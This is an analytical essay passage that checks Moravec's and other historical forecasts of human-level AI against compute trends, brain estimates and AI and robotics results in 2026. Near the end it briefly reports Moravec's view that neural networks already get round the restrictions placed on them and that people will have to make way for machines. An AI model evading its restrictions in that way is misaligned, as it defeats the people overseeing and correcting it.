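Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside each robot. If the robot's computer performed 10^14 operations per second, the supercomputer would perform 10^17. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about three years, and training GPT-6 Astra would take about three centuries. Moravec was right that training requires a much more powerful machine than running does, but his factor of 1,000 was too small for the way developers came to train language models.

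Developers can't make up for a slow computer by training for years. Epoch AI concludes that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. To complete 10^27 operations in nine months, a developer needs a computer about 400,000 times as fast as Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain. If a fixed budget bought twice the speed every 18 months, that computer would become affordable 28 years after hardware parity.

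The largest published estimate for a training run is nearly 10^27 operations, for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known, and finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. These figures are approximate because most companies keep the real ones secret. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI may estimate the total from the model's test scores. When its researchers checked this method against models with known totals, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

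On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks the strongest models probably took more and guesses 3 × 10^26 for one of them.

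McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, so the training computing that a given ability requires keeps falling. This matters for any forecast based on hardware, because the totals in the table show what developers used with the methods they had, and a better method might need much less. Twenty years of a child's learning at 10^14 operations per second adds up to less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's total, though a child's brain also starts with whatever structure evolution gave it.

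### Companies did not wait for cheap machines

The $20 million supercomputer that Moravec considered too expensive for developing AI in 1998 would cost about $40 million in today's money. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion, almost 900 times as much. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure equals the price of Moravec's supercomputer about every nine hours.

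This spending increased the supply of computing more than falling prices did. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total computing power of the world's AI chips has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. Computing power per dollar rose by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year, so buying more chips accounts for the remaining factor of 2.2, or about two-thirds of the growth measured in doublings. The split is rough because the two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, but a forecaster who extrapolated only price-performance would have missed most of the increase.

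The resulting machines far exceed the range of brain estimates that the forecasters argued about. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. That requires about 1.8 × 10^20 operations per second, or 1.8 million times Moravec's 1998 estimate for a brain. The original run took OpenAI 90 to 100 days, so its hardware must have been about 26,000 times as fast as Moravec's estimate.

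### Later estimates of the brain

The most thorough later estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting neuroscientists. One of his methods multiplies three ranges:

- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, on average.
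- Reproducing the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations.

Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates for the number of synapses, the signals per second at each synapse and the operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Kurzweil assumed 200 signals a second at every synapse, at least 200 times Carlsmith's rate, but their totals differ by less because Carlsmith allowed for more synapses and more operations per signal. After comparing several methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at under 10 per cent.

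His central figure is ten times Moravec's 1998 estimate and a hundred times the one from 1988. The next table shows what each possible answer means for the $1,000 machine. It uses Epoch AI's average price for AI chips at the end of 2025 and assumes that the chips use 16-bit numbers and that computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years.

| Brain's processing, per second | Cost of chips, end of 2025 | Year it falls to $1,000 in 1998 dollars |
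|---|---|---|
| 10^13 operations | $114 | Already passed |
| 10^14 operations | $1,140 | Already passed |
| 10^15 operations | $11,400 | 2030 |
| 10^16 operations | $114,000 | 2035 |
| 10^17 operations | $1.14 million | 2041 |
| 10^21 operations | $11.4 billion | 2064 |

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, Moravec's forecast of the 2020s will be slightly early. If the brain's computing power is instead 10^17 FLOP/s, a $1,000 machine that matches it is still 15 years away, assuming the trend lasts that long. This uncertainty makes little difference to AI companies, because even $1.14 million is a trivial sum for them. Their existing computers would fall short of the brain only if the figure were near 10^21 FLOP/s.

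### Vindication and luck

Gwern, a writer on AI, refers to Moravec's "vindication" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) and calls his 1988 forecast of 10 teraops for $1,000 by 2030 "remarkably accurate". The target was reached 11 to 16 years early, a large error for a 42-year forecast, and at the end of 2025 $1,000 bought about 24 times the computing power he had forecast for 2030. But that error is small compared with the more than hundred-million-fold improvement in price-performance needed to reach his target from the workstations of the mid-1980s. Few people in 1988 would have believed even his cautious figure. The date he forecast in 1998 was more accurate.

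Gwern also prints an alternative set of questions for Moravec by the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, including one about which part of his forecast was "accidentally right". The shift to graphics processors seems a fairly weak reason to call his hardware forecast accidental. He extrapolated from general-purpose computers, and $1,000 would have bought much less arithmetic in 2022 if video games had not created a mass market for graphics processors. But his chart already ran from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to microchips, and he expected engineers to keep finding new ways to continue the trend.

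The case for luck is stronger for the timing of useful AI. By the 32-bit count, a $1,000 computer matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power at the end of 2022, within weeks of the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI built on a version of GPT-3.5. Training GPT-3.5 on that computer would have taken 820 years. OpenAI could train it in months because it had access to a supercomputer and because neural networks learned efficiently enough. Neither the speed of a $1,000 computer nor the speed of a brain determines how much money a company will raise or how much text a network needs, so the two dates could easily have been decades apart.

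This objection is weaker against Moravec's more general claim, that computing power determines how fast AI advances, than against his threshold. If the general claim is true, companies that spend vastly more on computing should get results before the cheap machines arrive, and they did. McCandlish's remark about algorithms counts against the strongest version of the claim, that hardware is nearly all that matters.

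The effect of the money can be roughly estimated by supposing that a funder had kept to Moravec's $20 million, or about $40 million today, and spent it all on AI chips at the end of 2025. The chips would have a peak speed of about 3.5 × 10^18 operations per second at 16 bits. Large training runs typically achieve around 40 per cent of peak speed, so in nine months the funder could complete about 3 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4 about three years earlier. The same funder would have to wait until about 2034 for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

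## The forecast dates against AI and robotics in 2026

In December 2026, most of the dates that forecasters in the 1980s and 1990s gave for human-level machines were still in the future. The table lists their main forecasts of what machines would be able to do, roughly in order of date. Two of Moravec's forecasts come from interviews, Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995) and Bertocchini's *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998). "Passed" means the date went by without the event.

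| Forecaster | Year | Event | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat | 1989 | Cyc learns mostly by itself, from text | End of 1994 | Passed |
| De Garis | 1996 | An artificial brain of a billion neurons | 2001 | Passed, at 7.5 per cent of the target |
| Moravec | 1998 | Useful robots for the mass market | About 2003 | Met, by the Roomba |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum | 1987 | A system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge | About 2004 | Passed, though language models came close some 20 years later |
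| Moravec | 1991 | Robots that do simple household chores | 2000–2010 | Passed |
| Moravec | 1991 | Robots that adapt to a home and that owners can train | 2010–2020 | Passed |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | A machine about as good as a person at mathematics, science and industry | 1995–2023, on his likelier figures | Passed, though AI does part of this work |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A machine passes a valid Turing test | 2029 | Open |
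| Moravec | 1991 | Robots that learn new jobs by imitation and rehearsal | 2020–2030 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Open |
| Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | By 2038 | Open |
| Moravec | 1995 | Robots do every job at least as well as people | 2040 | Open |
| Denning | 1990 | Machines do what people then called thinking, and people still see them as machines | 2040 | First half met |
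| Kurzweil | 1990 | A machine passes the Turing test beyond reasonable doubt | 2020–2070 | Open |

Among the forecasts of machines that equal or surpass people, only Solomonoff's has passed its latest date, and only if we use the time range he thought more likely for developing his general theory of problem solving. If the theory had taken the full 50 years he allowed, his machine would be due in the 2040s.

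The forecasts whose dates have passed were mostly for earlier steps, and most of them failed. These failures are weaker evidence against the later dates than they seem, because developers can skip a step, as they did when they built language models without Cyc's hand-entered knowledge.

### Intellectual work

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's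 *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Fourteen years earlier, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, had used this conjecture as an example of something nobody can date. They distinguished "grind", hard work of a known kind, from insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, and the steady progress behind Moore's law is the extreme case. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when somebody will settle a famous problem, because they can't tell how far away the missing idea is. Armstrong and Sotala argued that a forecast based on computing power treats human-level intelligence as a matter of grind, so the forecaster has to show that no new insight is needed, which many don't try to do.

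The proof makes their distinction less sharp. It took insight, but much of that insight came from a general model whose ability depends heavily on large-scale training, which is closer to grind. A forecast based on computing doesn't fail just because AI still needs new ideas, if enough computing can produce them. Still, nobody could have predicted the date of the proof from chip prices.

Other 2026 results were also specialist-level. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. They also took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

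Human-level machine intelligence also includes the ability to do ordinary paid work, and the same models are much less impressive at that. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic, and two other leading models on about 21 per cent each. That is very fast progress, but even Claude Fable 5.2 produced worse work than the professional on almost three projects in five. The index also covers only work that can be done at a computer and delivered as a finished product.

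AI research shows a similar mixture. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, double the share in March. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Fortune (2026) reports that several teams stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. But people still choose the research priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing.

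In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, something close to Solomonoff's Milestone E will arrive about five years after the end of the range he considered more likely.

### Robots

Moravec expected robots that could dust, make deliveries and take out the rubbish by 2010. In 2026 many homes had a robot vacuum cleaner, but no robot that did all these chores was a common household product.

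The New York Times describes videos of humanoid robots from Figure and other companies doing harder tasks, such as folding laundry, putting away toys and sorting components in a BMW factory in South Carolina. Companies hope to train such robots on recordings of people moving, much as they train language models on text. But the videos don't show how often the robots fail, so they are weak evidence that the robots are ready for homes. Moravec had learned from the companies of the 1980s that customers would reject a robot that went wrong once a month.

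In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) forecasts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system. If he is right about hands, a robot that can do housework as well as a person will arrive more than 26 years after Moravec's date for chore robots, and Moravec's 2040 date for every job will be very hard to meet.

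Brooks has relevant experience and a stake in the outcome. He co-founded the company that made the Roomba, and his current company, Robust.AI, builds automated carts for warehouses, so he has backed simpler machines than humanoids. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since. He judges that they have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers thought them pessimistic in 2018.

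Brooks's forecast could still be too pessimistic if AI speeds up robotics as it has sped up programming. Anthropic reports that its new models have made substantial progress on robotics tests. Better software would help a robot decide how to grip a cup, but Brooks's doubts are also about the robot's hand, which lacks sensors and motors that a language model can't supply just by writing code.

Self-driving taxis are the most successful example of a robot doing a job that people used to do. Waymo runs them without a driver on board in several American cities. Brooks writes that on December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. The cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm the decision. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and so many requests came in at once that the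 staff couldn't keep up, leaving cars waiting and blocking intersections.

Waymo also pays people about $20 a time, through an app called Honk, for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open, which a human taxi driver would do as part of the job. The car does most of the driving but not everything else a driver does, so whether it matches a human driver depends on which tasks are counted.

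AI and robotics have also developed in the opposite order to Moravec's timetable. He put dusting in the first generation of robots and research in the fourth, thirty years later. AI was doing research before robots that could dust a shelf became common. Moravec's paradox, that reasoning is easier for machines than perceiving and moving, was a better guide to the order than his timetable.

### Definitions of human level

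Two forecasts from 2026 show how much depends on the definition of human-level intelligence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the door of a Waymo taxi suggest opposite conclusions about whether machines reached it in a given year.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do. On November 25 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

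The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a harder milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Both dates assume that AI reaches this milestone this century.

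By Legg's definition and date, Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2029 look about right, and Moravec's dates of 2038 and 2040 may be ten years too late for everything except robot bodies. By the panel's definition and dates, every open forecast in the table is too early except Kurzweil's range of 2020 to 2070. Readers who agree about what AI can do can therefore still disagree about whether the forecasters of the 1990s were cautious or reckless.

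Definitions don't account for the whole gap of more than twenty years. Legg has spent his career at a company that is trying to build such a machine, which may make him optimistic. The panel answered in April and May, before the proofs and the freelance results of the autumn, and some of its members might give earlier dates now.

The word "every" probably makes the panel's definition much harder to meet. AI improves at different speeds in different occupations, so a machine meets the definition only when it has overtaken people in the occupation where AI improves most slowly. By then it will be far ahead of them in most of the others. Bostrom expected a short wait between human-level machines and superintelligence. That wait may be very short if human level means matching people at everything, but it could last for many years if it means Legg's minimal AGI.

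Moravec's forecast in Platt's interview was broader still. He said that by 2040 "there will be no job people can do better than robots", as quoted by Elon University. That covers plumbers and nurses as well as chemists, so the forecast could fail if robots lacked the manual skill, even if machines could do every intellectual task.

The Turing test doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, but *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) explains that people still disagree about whether language models have passed the test and what it would mean if they had.

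Human-level machine intelligence, meaning the ability to do about the full range of a person's intellectual work, had not arrived by December 2026. A machine that falls short on most freelance projects doesn't meet that standard, however good it is at mathematics. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion will begin in 2027, according to jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. That would be three years before the end of Vinge's window.

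### Moravec's own verdict

Moravec, by then 77 and retired, gave his view of all this in an interview in April 2026, after almost two decades of public silence. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) recounts the interview in Chinese. He had stopped giving talks because he was tired of travelling to persuade people and preferred to build industrial robots at his company, Seegrid. He now spent much of his time discussing nuclear power and starship designs with ChatGPT.

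He thought that AI was broadly on the course he had forecast and that the rest would not take long. He had been right that AI would need enormous computing power, and he said that his disagreement with McCarthy about this was his main reason for writing his books. But he took little credit for foresight and said that sometimes a person is just lucky.

Moravec had expected engineers to build an advanced AI out of modules, each written to provide a particular ability or to permit or forbid a particular kind of behaviour. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was developing modern neural networks on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec, like most people, did not take the work seriously. It reminded him of a cargo cult, in which people build a bamboo control tower and expect aeroplanes to land, because Hinton seemed to be copying the outward form of the brain without understanding how it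 worked. Moravec was astonished when ChatGPT appeared and, in his view, such networks passed the Turing test almost overnight.

His surprise is a little odd, because neural networks fit his general argument better than his own modules did. He had long held, rightly, that enough computing power could make up for missing theory, but he didn't apply this principle to the software. Training a network does apply it, by using computing power to find a program that nobody understands well enough to write.

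In 2018 Brooks also forecast that the next big thing in AI would come no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already published the key paper. Language models became the big thing in 2023, and the paper behind them had come out in June 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the year. He says he was forecasting how fast research ideas spread, not what the ideas would be. Moravec, similarly, was better at forecasting how fast computing would improve than what people would run on it.

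The surprise about networks also changed Moravec's view of whether people could control their successors. In 1998 he told Bertocchini that people could make the machines "tame", with supporting humanity as their most basic motivation. That assumed somebody would write the motivation into the program. In 2026 he pointed out that neural networks were already getting round the restrictions placed on them, and concluded that people would have to make way for the machines in any case.

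Moravec's claim that AI is on course is hard to test, because the dates he gave for humanlike machines are still more than ten years away. He was also judging his own forecasts, and when Kurzweil did the same, he gave himself scores twice as high as volunteers did. In the interview, Moravec said that his latest vacuum cleaner, a Roborock, was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. This is evidence against his claim, because by his 1991 timetable he should have owned a much more capable robot years earlier. AI can be on course only if its success with language and mathematics makes up for the delay in robotics.

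### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Moravec, Vinge and the others are too few to show whether people can forecast this event. Armstrong and Sotala therefore looked at a much larger set. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year:

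- For a range, he took the middle year, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median answer.
- For a forecast of something slightly below or above human level, he used its date unchanged.

He also labelled each forecaster an expert, meaning someone who worked in AI or a related field, or a non-expert, such as a journalist.

This procedure makes the forecasts comparable but discards information about their uncertainty. For example, the rule for ranges reduces Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 to the single year 2017. Judged by that date, his forecast failed nine years ago, although his actual window runs until 2030.

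The experts' forecasts were often fifty years apart. When two forecasts are that far apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. Many of the experts must therefore have been badly wrong, whatever the true date is.

Experts and non-experts also chose very similar distances:

| Group | Forecasts | 16 to 25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 | 39% |

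Armstrong and Sotala took this as weak evidence for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. That distance suits forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The main forecasters of the 1980s and 1990s mostly looked further ahead. Moravec allowed 50 years in 1988, Bostrom 35 and Kurzweil 30. Only Vinge's middle year, 24 years away, falls in the popular range.

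A second popular theory is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, the editor of Wired, named it the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and 12 of these, or 22 per cent, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that ten-year window, so there is little sign of the effect.

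Moravec doesn't fit the theory either. He would be about 90 in 2038, and he said in the 2026 interview that even in the 1990s he hadn't expected to live long enough to move his mind into a computer.

Armstrong and Sotala thought poor results were unsurprising. Psychologists have found that experts do best at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. A person who forecasts human-level AI does it once or twice and may wait forty years for the answer. Breaking the problem into parts and building a model can help. Armstrong and Sotala credit Kurzweil, Hanson and Waltz with doing so, but cite Good's 1962 date as a forecast based only on feeling.

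They are less generous to Bostrom, citing his 1998 paper as an example of the argument that AI will arrive when computers reach some key speed. This seems unfair, because Bostrom wrote at length about how researchers might develop the software, even if the fifteen years he allowed for it began as a wild guess.

### Whether later forecasters learned anything

In 1988 Moravec had placed human-level robots forty years away, and ten years later he still placed them forty years away. In *Interview with Hans Moravec*, Bertocchini put the joke about twenty years to him and asked whether this would be like fusion power. Moravec answered that the date for the hardware had moved closer, from 2030 to about 2025, because computers were improving faster than before, even though his estimate of the brain's processing had gone up. He said he had kept forty years for the robots because he had become conservative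 in his old age and was allowing a leisurely ten years for each generation. He added that "vigorous young developers may get there in less than 30 years", which would mean before 2028.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* tests for the same pattern in a later version of the Singularity Institute's collection. It correlates the year of each forecast with the number of years the forecaster expected to wait. The correlation would be −1 if everybody had predicted the same date, such as 2040, because the expected wait would have shrunk by one year every year. It would be about zero if people had said "twenty or thirty years" in every decade. The actual correlation was 0.13, so later forecasters expected to wait about as long as earlier ones, or very slightly longer.

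Most of the forecasts come from the last decade or two of the collection, so this number is weak evidence about the long run. AI Impacts also made a simpler comparison, with a similar result. It divided the forecasts into those made before and after 2000 and calculated what share of each group expected AI within 10 years, 20 years and so on. The shares never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance.

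Computers became thousands of times cheaper, and expert systems became popular and then fell out of favor, yet forecasters still expected to wait about as long. This suggests their dates didn't depend much on what was happening in the field.

But AI Impacts points out that a sensible person could also keep saying that AI is the same number of years away. Suppose somebody thinks that AI depends on a discovery with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given year. That person will always see an even chance of it within about 23 years, and could reasonably say so in 1980, 1990 and 2000. This defence doesn't apply to Moravec, because he forecast steady progress along a known path, so the remaining distance should shrink.

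Kurzweil is an exception to the pattern. He has kept to 2029 since 1999, so his expected wait has shrunk from thirty years to three. Because a fixed date can turn out to be wrong, his forecast is more useful than one that keeps moving.

### Who speaks and which forecasts people remember

Armstrong and Sotala also looked separately at 15 forecasts that had already failed. They found much the same spread of waiting times as in the whole collection and inferred that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors, but AI Impacts shows that this doesn't follow.

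Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 three people each make a forecast, one for ten years ahead, one for twenty and one for thirty. By the end of 2010 no human-level machine has appeared:

| Wait expected | Forecasts made | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 3 |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 |
| 30 years | 3 | 1 |

Half of the failed forecasts were for ten years ahead, compared with only a third of all forecasts. Short forecasts fall due sooner, so the failed ones tend to have shorter waits than the field's forecasts as a whole. If the failed forecasts in the real collection resemble all the others, recent forecasters must have chosen shorter waits than earlier ones did. Neither conclusion is very secure, because there are only 15 failures.

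The same effect distorts any list of failed predictions. Until human-level machines exist, every forecast of them whose date has passed will be wrong. This would be true even if forecasters as a group were perfectly accurate on average, because the dates that are too early pass before the correct ones.

People who publish dates also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts found six forecasts in the collection from before 1980, and all six gave a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had been equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of this would have been less than 2 per cent. But in Michie's 1972 poll the median wait was about 50 years, longer than in most of the ten surveys since 2005. The poll offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, so its median is rough. Still, the specialists who answered it seem to have been much more cautious than those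 who made public statements in the same period.

Cautious researchers rarely give a date that can be quoted, so they rarely appear in collections of forecast dates. Muehlhauser found a 1981 article in which Minsky, asked when a truly intelligent machine might arrive, repeated McCarthy's answer of "four to 400 years". Minsky later said that this had been his view all along. Speaking up also risked a researcher's reputation, since AI was, as Drew McDermott wrote in 1976, "always on the border of respectability".

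The forecasts in the collection aren't independent of one another either. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of them came from just three groups:

- the earliest AI scientists
- a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s
- people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012

These forecasters belonged to a close circle and borrowed each other's numbers. Vinge and Bostrom both relied on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and Huxiu notes that Moravec's charts strongly influenced Kurzweil's. Moravec extrapolated his estimate from the retina, so if the retina is not representative of the brain, the error affects several forecasts. Their rough agreement on the 2020s and 2030s is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent forecasters would be.

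People also remember the bold forecasts of the early years much better than the careful ones. Muehlhauser gives the example of the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 discussed an Air Force study's forecast that machines would do little important military thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider hoped people and computers would work in partnership for about 15 years until then, but added that the period "may be 10 or 500".

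Before reading all of Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine in November 2026, jefftk had only seen people cite its paragraph about the intelligence explosion. That paragraph contains no date, so the passing years can't refute it. Good also wrote in the paper that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century, but that forecast is now mostly forgotten. Readers who know only the paragraph about the intelligence explosion will think Good was a better forecaster than he was.

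People also single out forecasters whose predictions turned out well. Moravec is famous in 2026 partly because computing power proved so important, and Gwern sought him out for that reason. But somebody was likely to look good by chance. If twenty people had spread their dates for human-level machines evenly over the twenty-first century, one of them would be within three years of the right answer wherever in the century it fell, and would seem remarkably foresighted. Moravec's case is stronger than this, because he published his reasoning and made separate hardware forecasts that turned out well. His fame lends much less support to his date for humanlike robots.

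Brooks's method avoids much of this selection. He published his predictions together, doesn't change their wording, and has promised to score all of them every January until 2050. But he still chose which predictions to publish. He recalls that in 2018, when bitcoin was at around $13,000, he almost included a date by which it would have fallen to $200. He left it out because he realised he knew nothing about cryptocurrency prices. His scorecard therefore measures how well he forecasts in fields where he felt sure enough to publish.
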